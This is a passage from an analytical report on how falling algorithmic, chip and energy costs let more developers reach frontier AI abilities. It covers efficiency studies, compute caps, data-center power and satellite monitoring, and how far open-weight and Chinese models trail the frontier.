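| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |

Because the gains multiply, the team calculates each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 89% in the first version and 88% in the revision. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, gives the 6,930× total. Both totals are much closer to 22,000× than the ablation results were.

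The weak point is how far the conclusion extrapolates from the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The frontier figure is about 65,000 times larger, so the result depends on two lines staying straight across nearly five orders of magnitude. In the revised paper, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860× depending on the assumptions. The 22,000× that the team set out to explain falls within that range, but it is about 45 times the lower end.

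The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

Another of their assumptions probably understates scale dependence. They treated the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The studies differ widely on its size, with one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at only 10^20 FLOP.

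Forethought, a research group, also compares two ways of adding up the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it actually did, the first version of Gundlach's paper implies a total of 21,400×, or a doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the total is 155×, or a doubling every 13 months, and most of that comes from the switch to the transformer.

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today with a transformer. Growth in the transformer's lead over the LSTM won't reduce that requirement next year. Only a method that improves on today's transformers can do that, and a past rate that includes the growing lead over an obsolete design is a poor guide to how often such methods will arrive. Scher's catch-up estimates avoid this problem because they compare the compute used by real models that reached the same score.

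Two large innovations are too few to say much about when another might come. One reader of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing the paper, thought that progress would be slow without more hardware, because everything except the two big changes had been small. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, the effect of a third can't be predicted.

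### Gains from better data

Patel and Han ran experiments on data, which Gundlach's team did not. At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found a 12-fold efficiency gain from data, compared with 3.7-fold from models. This suggests that data is a source of progress small developers can use.

To separate the effects of training recipes and data, Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years. The recipes run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the datasets include Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection from across the web, filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves a model. Patel and Han scored every model on ten fairly easy benchmarks because measuring loss on one dataset would favor models trained on similar text. The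 benchmark results were noisier than loss measurements would have been.

The gains from better data and from better models hardly depended on each other. The sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. A small developer could therefore download a better dataset and get most of its benefit without changing anything else.

Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for larger models. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity and leaves less for good text, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is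 best not to filter at all.

They also caution against dismissing the model improvements. Much of that work made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, rather than saving FLOP at a given size. An experiment with small models captures almost none of this benefit.

So the two studies are compatible. Better data seem to help small runs most, while the transformer and the Chinchilla rule help large runs most. Neither study covers post-training or the steep 2026 fall in the losses that OpenAI published and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed.

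### What real models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. They used this figure to convert other advantages into equivalent amounts of compute. If a developer's models scored 0.79 higher in log-odds at the same compute, that developer was in effect ten times as efficient.

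At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The training compute of the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the progress that all developers shared was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

At lower capability levels, efficiency mattered much more. The least compute any major developer needed to score 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gundlach's finding of slow progress for small models, because the two teams measured different things. Better data, post-training or training on a stronger model's outputs can also raise a test score, and some of the 8,000-fold fall may come from developers who tuned small models to tests of this kind.

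Other developers could not copy all of these efficiency gains. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. A company that trained one model efficiently did not always do so again. Within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to improvements in small models.

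The method can't detect the kind of innovation that Gundlach's team found, because its equation gives every developer the same slope and so holds a company's advantage constant at every scale.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the start-up Magic, reports matching the pre-trained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly $500,000 of chip time. The ratio varies with the test text, from 45× on research papers to 127× on mathematics problems. Magic measured loss, so the comparison doesn't cover post-training. But it shows that a small company without an enormous cluster can develop techniques that save a lot of compute, and that such savings aren't limited to the largest runs.

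### What scale dependence means for a small lab

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

With the innovation, a lab that has 10^20 FLOP gets the result of a run 10% larger, a gain that may be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. A lab with 10^25 FLOP gets the result of a run four times as large. The large lab's effective compute therefore grows from 100,000 times the small lab's to about 360,000 times, although both use the same published method.

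The innovation reduces the compute needed for frontier abilities, so one that used to take 4 × 10^25 FLOP now takes 10^25. This helps a developer who was just short of the frontier, but not one who has only enough compute for 10^20 FLOP.

Davidson writes about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without needing more chips. Forecasts of it often rely on past growth in algorithmic efficiency. But if a company invents a technique and then makes its training runs 1,000 times larger, some of the gain it later measures comes from the extra compute, which would not be available if hardware were fixed.

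He argues that this bias is small if companies compare each new model with their own recent methods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3×. To remove the bias, the company could test its 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. If its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that test result, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

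More frequent comparisons reduce the bias further. In the mixture-of-experts example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.3. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, three months of growth would inflate the measured gain by only about 4%.

Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. If he is right, the rumored gains of 10× a year inside leading companies mostly reflect new methods rather than larger runs. But the companies would have measured those gains at the scale of their own runs, so a small lab that copied the methods might gain much less.

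### Limiting research by limiting compute

If efficiency gains weaken controls on compute, a government might try to slow them by restricting researchers' compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how well that would work. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the experiments in each innovation's original paper took.

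Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, which would cost about $70 at the price per FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's training run. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute because they only made the same mathematics run more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short test.

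Barnett also estimated that capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably leave rival states with enough hardware for this kind of research.

The count leaves out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the published ones. It also leaves out later work to confirm that an idea works at scale, which took a lot of compute for the largest advances Josephson studied. Researchers under a cap would presumably waste less, though, so Barnett's figures don't show the minimum either.

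Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and the typical project will have hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research, though they would still be only a hundredth to a tenth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

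Because some efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs also makes them harder to discover. Researchers can easily overlook or discard an idea that gives only a 1.1× gain in every run they are allowed to carry out. Forethought therefore expects a firm cap on run size to hold up better than the usual threefold yearly fall in required compute would suggest, and expects less need to restrict research as well.

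The opposite policy, restricting research while training runs keep growing, looks weaker because scale-dependent improvements become more obvious as runs grow. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100 at today's scale, and a ban on research could hardly keep that advantage hidden for long.

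## Cheaper chips and the energy they use

The second premise of the erosion argument is that the money and energy needed for each FLOP fall over time. Both are falling, but the number of FLOP needed for a given ability is falling much faster.

### Speed, price and energy efficiency

A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, determines how many chips a developer needs to finish a training run on time. Its price-performance, in FLOP per dollar, determines what the run costs. Its energy efficiency, in FLOP per joule, determines how much electricity the run uses. Chip makers usually quote energy efficiency as FLOP/s per watt, which is the same number, because a watt is one joule per second.

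A chip's speed, performance per dollar and performance per watt don't have to improve together. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one but also costs twice as much and draws twice as much power, a cluster needs half as many chips to do the same work, but the chip and electricity bills stay the same.

Epoch AI tracks trends in chip speed, energy efficiency and price. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) covers speed, and *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) covers energy efficiency. The price trend comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales from 2023 to 2025.

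| Measure | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP/s per chip, at 16 bits | 36% | 2.3 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |
| FLOP per joule | 40% | 2 years |

The energy figure dates from October 2024, before most new purchases were of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found slower progress, with energy efficiency doubling every 3 years and FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years.

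The price trend has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The estimate uses peak speeds and the purchase price of the chip, excluding the rest of the server.

The price of computing depends on the buyer. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar that Google spent on its own TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much. Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. So only a few very large companies get the lowest prices, and small developers can't. Earlier in 2025, the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, gave only a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

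If FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year, a tenfold gain takes almost six years. Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a single year. If both rates hold, the cost of training a model to that ability falls about 15-fold a year, and chips account for only about 15% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. With Ho's older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, the chips' share is about a quarter.

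### What lower precision adds

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 makes it less precise but lets the same chip do about twice as many operations per second. Counting only operations therefore makes the chip look better, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

Epoch AI's price trend largely avoids the problem by counting bit-operations (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Rahman's speed trend avoids it by using 16-bit operations throughout. Gains from lower precision therefore come on top of these trends.

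The B300, the chip inside the GB300, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 when both run at 16 bits. Switching the B300 from 16 bits to 8 doubles its speed, to five times that of the H100 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the B300's peak is 13.5 × 10^15 operations per second, nearly 14 times the H100's speed at 16 bits, and most of that gain comes from the number format.

Developers get this benefit only if training still works with lower-precision numbers, as it did for DeepSeek-V3. The gains are also finite, since a 4-bit format can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1.

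### The energy in a run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW at full load. If we allow 1.4 kW per chip to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, the run uses about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh). It needs about 29,000 chips and 41 megawatts (MW) to finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours.

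Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good guide to the B300's power use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that 110,000 GB300s added about 251 MW of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. That is 2.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI's figures for 99 AI data centers imply that cooling and other overheads add about 30% on average, which brings the total to 3 kW per chip.

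Huawei's most powerful chip is the Ascend 950DT, which it planned to ship from late 2026. According to Epoch AI, its peak is 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so about half that at 16. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects the power of a future building full of these chips, which implies about 1.8 kW of IT power each. The older Ascend 910C, which does most of the work at that site today, draws about 1.5 kW. With the same 30% for overheads and the same utilisation, the results are:

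| Chip | Power per chip | Chip-hours | Energy | To finish in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 70 million | 98 GWh | 29,000 chips, 41 MW |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.0 kW | 28 million | 83 GWh | 12,000 chips, 35 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2.0 kW | 92 million | 180 GWh | 38,000 chips, 75 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2.3 kW | 139 million | 320 GWh | 58,000 chips, 134 MW |

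The B300 reduces the number of chips needed by 60% but the energy by only about 15%. It is faster partly because it draws more power. The energy saving depends on the allowance for overheads, and rises to about 27% if an H100 really needs 1.6 kW. Both figures are much lower than a few years of 40% annual gains would produce. Lower precision saves more, since the same run at 8 bits would take about 42 GWh. Nvidia claims that Rubin, its next generation, has 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

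The Ascend 950DT does worse on this measure than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei made the new chip's computing dies about 40% smaller, probably because Chinese factories produce too many defects in large ones. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC in Taiwan.

Assuming 40% utilisation is also generous to Huawei, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

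### Why total power use still rises

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the power of the largest site still grows about 2.3-fold a year. At the same rate of efficiency improvement, the electricity used for a frontier training run triples each year if training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues used.

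Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025 and 946 MW by June 2026. Its computing capacity also grew fourfold, to the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, so almost all of the growth came from adding more chips and the power to run them. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027.

A developer using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, could carry out a training run of about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Including 30% for overheads, the run would use about 3,000 GWh, about 30 times as much as the H100 example. This is an upper limit on a run there, because Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division share the site.

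The 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including overheads, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Idle time and maintenance typically keep their average power use to 60% to 80% of capacity.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Together these chips have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is about 13% of Colossus 2.

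| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity, in H100s | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. It also gets about 2.5 times as much from each dollar of capital cost. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, less than 8% of what it projects for Colossus 2 a year earlier.

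### What electricity can and can't replace

Wasted electricity is a minor expense in a large training run. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) gives a 2025 electricity price of $56 per megawatt-hour for some Chinese regions. At that price, electricity for the 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $5 million on B300s and $18 million on Ascend 950DTs. The 58,000 Ascend chips would cost over $1 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. The developer could reuse the chips for other runs, but the extra electricity, about $13 million, would hardly affect whether it could afford to train the model.

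The harder problem is having enough generating capacity and grid connections, and here China has an advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's vast power buildout could help it narrow the gap with the US. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 relies on that advantage. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack, and uses about four times as much power.

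This approach requires more chips as well as more electricity, so extra electricity isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's entire output for the year would provide less computing power than Colossus 2.

The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before US export rules tightened in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Chinese demand for Huawei's AI chips already exceeded supply and that the company had put off selling them widely abroad.

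A developer with too few chips can run them for longer. The part of Horinger already in operation could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days at 40% utilisation, and Colossus 2 could complete it in less than three days. But Horinger would need nearly four years to match a 100-day run on Colossus 2, and by then the model would be long out of date.

Chinese developers can also save their best chips for training by running finished models on domestic chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware. The company said Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial production traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each was generated at about 138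 tokens per second.

Those speeds depend heavily on caching, which lets the system reuse earlier results when the same text recurs. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports a cache hit rate of 97.2%. If that is the share of input tokens served from the cache, the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per request. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID research institute, told the newspaper that moving more inference to domestic chips could free high-end ones for developing new models.

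DeepSeek's figures show that Huawei's chips can run a commercial service, but not how many chips or how much electricity the service needs. They also don't show that the chips can train a frontier model. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests that training is much harder than running a service.

### What power use reveals to outsiders

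Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. This equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates from their type and size how much heat they can remove, and works out how much power the computers could be using. Its *Satellite Explorer* also marks substations, on-site power plants and backup generators.

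Cottier and Bye ruled out one of three zones at Horinger because its buildings had far too few cooling towers for AI chips. They also found signs of which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture.

Company documents provide a check on the method. For June 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and 900 MW based on the power supply. Figures in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing imply at least 830 MW for the servers.

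Outsiders may get a better count than officials. In April 2026, campaigners sued xAI, as SpaceX's AI business was then called, over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. They believed there were 33, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, though some may have arrived after the regulator's count.

Converting power into computing capacity is less reliable, because it requires knowing which chips a site uses. With the chips at Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 MW would support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s rather than 81,000. Cottier and Bye had to infer the chips from Huawei's sales and each building's opening date. Even an observer who knew the chips would struggle to identify the 10^26 FLOP run at Colossus 2, because it would use only about 3% of the site's power.

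Better energy efficiency makes a run of a given ability harder to notice:

average power = FLOP needed ÷ (FLOP per joule × seconds of training)

The H100 run needed 41 MW, less than most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks use. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year and nothing else changes, the same run will need about 15 MW in three years. That is still as much power as a sizable industrial facility uses, but a developer could cut it to 5 MW by taking 300 days instead of 100.

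Using fewer FLOP reduces the power needed by much more. If the training compute for that ability also falls 3× a year, the power needed after three years is about 0.55 MW, roughly what 400 H100s draw today. If it falls 10× a year, the power needed is 15 kW, which a small office building could supply. The largest sites will probably be drawing several gigawatts by then. Frontier developers will therefore be easier to locate by satellite, but it will be almost impossible to spot someone reproducing their work from three years earlier.

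## Who can train a frontier model

As training gets cheaper, small developers can reproduce last year's best model, and the largest developers can build a better one. The erosion argument's third premise is that many more actors can reach a given ability, and its fourth is that this ability stays dangerous no matter how far ahead the leading developers are.

### Three budgets and one ability

Pilz and colleagues join their functions for hardware and algorithms into one:

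p = f_a(f_h(i))

When chips or algorithms improve, the curve of performance *p* against investment *i* shifts left and up. Reaching a given performance then takes less investment (the access effect), and a given investment achieves higher performance (the performance effect).

They then follow three kinds of developer: large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very small budgets. They first assume that budgets stay fixed, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained.

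Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large developer can spend $1 billion on a training run, a mid-sized company $10 million and a university group $100,000. Suppose also that training a model with a certain ability costs $10 billion today, and that this cost falls tenfold each year.

| Year | Cost of the ability | Who can newly afford it | Large developer's effective compute, as a multiple of what the ability needs |
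| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | 0.1 |
| 1 | $1 billion | Large developer | 1 |
| 3 | $10 million | Mid-sized company | 100 |
| 5 | $100,000 | University group | 10,000 |

The falling cost is the access effect, and the rising multiple is the performance effect. The mid-sized company has a hundredth of the large developer's budget. Because the cost takes two years to fall a hundredfold, the mid-sized company stays two years behind.

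Large developers have raised their budgets fastest, and they keep many of their best methods secret, so their lead can grow. If the large developer in the example tripled its spending every year while the mid-sized company's spending stayed constant, the large developer's budget would go from 100 times the other's to 24,300 times in five years. However, some developers publish their models' weights, so others can use those models without paying to train their own.

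A lead is valuable only if better performance is useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget brings almost no benefit on that task and small developers catch up. In trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slight advantage can be worth a great deal.

### Why spending rises as training gets cheaper

After DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train a good model, Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that demand for AI chips would probably rise, while many commentators expected it to fall.

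When the price of an AI service falls, total spending on it can rise or fall, depending on how much more customers buy. Suppose the price falls by 90%. If customers buy 20 times as much, total spending doubles, and economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods. If they buy only five times as much, spending halves, and AI is a gross complement.

The price of computers collapsed between 1959 and 2000, yet spending on them grew from a negligible share of US GDP to about 1%. That share declined after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most customers already had what they needed and few wanted, for example, a second phone, even a cheap one.

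AI still looks like the early computer industry. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed to train a model to a given ability fell. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending, though it may not have caused this increase. Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising if AI can take over much of the work people do, since wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%. If models stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot, the market would become saturated and spending would fall.

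The cost of a frontier run has grown accordingly. Pilz and colleagues cite at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly at most $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. For newer models, outsiders have to infer the cost from estimates of compute. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. At DeepSeek-V3's training cost per FLOP, those runs would have cost about $110 million and $850 million. If the equipment lasts five years, a 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would account for roughly $2 billion of the site's $35.8 billion capital cost.

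Those figures cover only the final training run. If that run accounts for about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, the research compute behind a $110 million run costs about a billion dollars.

Companies that follow the leaders pay far less for compute. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, and cost about $10 million at the same price. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150, with overlapping margins of error. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

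### The case for the meek

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that leading developers' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep raising their budgets. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget.

The argument starts from a scaling law with steeply diminishing returns:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

Here *L* is the loss, which has a floor of 1.7, and *C* is the effective compute. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes only 30% of the loss above that floor.

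The team assumes that every developer benefits equally from better chips (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year), and that all of them train on the same kind of data. The leader also raises its spending by about 3.6× a year, while the meek developer always spends $1,000. If both begin with $1,000, which was roughly a frontier budget in 2017, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's spending | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
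| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, because the leader has little reducible loss left. Under the older scaling law from Kaplan's team, in which returns diminish more slowly, the peak comes after roughly a decade. The $110 trillion in the last row is about the size of the world economy, so the leader's budget would have to stop growing long before then, which would help the meek model.

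The paper's own data support this better for models that are cheap to use than for models trained with little compute. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models overall. But when the team sorted models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or widening.

The weakest premise is that everyone trains on the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure how their model applies when AI systems learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. That kind of training has since become central, and models with similar loss can now differ greatly in what they can do, as GPT-4o and o3 do.

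### Gaps that close and gaps that don't

A year later, the same MIT group qualified its claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, as long as the meek developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and hardly any useful measure grows that slowly.

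The same improvement can look quite different on two measures. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If *ε* is the chance of an error at each step, the longest task it completes half the time has about

n = 0.69 / ε

steps. Say a cheap model makes errors on 1% of steps and the best model on 0.1%. They are 0.9 percentage points apart on a test of single steps, and they can complete tasks of 69 and 690 steps. Later the cheap model reaches 0.1% and the best one 0.001%. The test now shows a gap of only 0.1 points, but the tasks are 690 and 69,000 steps long.

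Buyers who want short pieces of code and check each one will gradually stop caring which model wrote them, but those who want a model to work unsupervised for weeks will keep paying for the best. Similarly, a chess engine on any cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, but it still loses to a stronger engine.

Fogelson and colleagues' proofs concern the long run and assume that methods spread to everyone. Secret methods would slow the convergence. Even on a measure with an upper limit, the leaders may pull further ahead for years before the gap starts to shrink.

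### How far behind the followers are

The ECI has no upper limit and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so Fogelson and colleagues would expect a lasting gap on this scale. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed models, by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to late May 2026.

Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it. This test is lenient because an open model can pass with a slightly lower score. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In Ivanov's data, the best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year. At that pace 8 points take about seven months, so six months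 may be the more realistic figure.

The true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Developers of closed models also leave some of their strongest models unreleased, so those models have no score.

Chinese models have been further behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Part of the difference is probably that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models until late 2024.

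Kimi K3 seemed to change this. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's front-end coding tests. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks".

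K3's results on broader tests were less dramatic. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

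In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with each era. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

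That trend has only three data points, and it compares each open model with the model that opened the era, not with the best one available when the open model arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a new model every 51 days on average, so a follower can match the older model sooner and still be just as far behind the best one. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the team's own benchmarks, but the team still prefers Fable for daily work.

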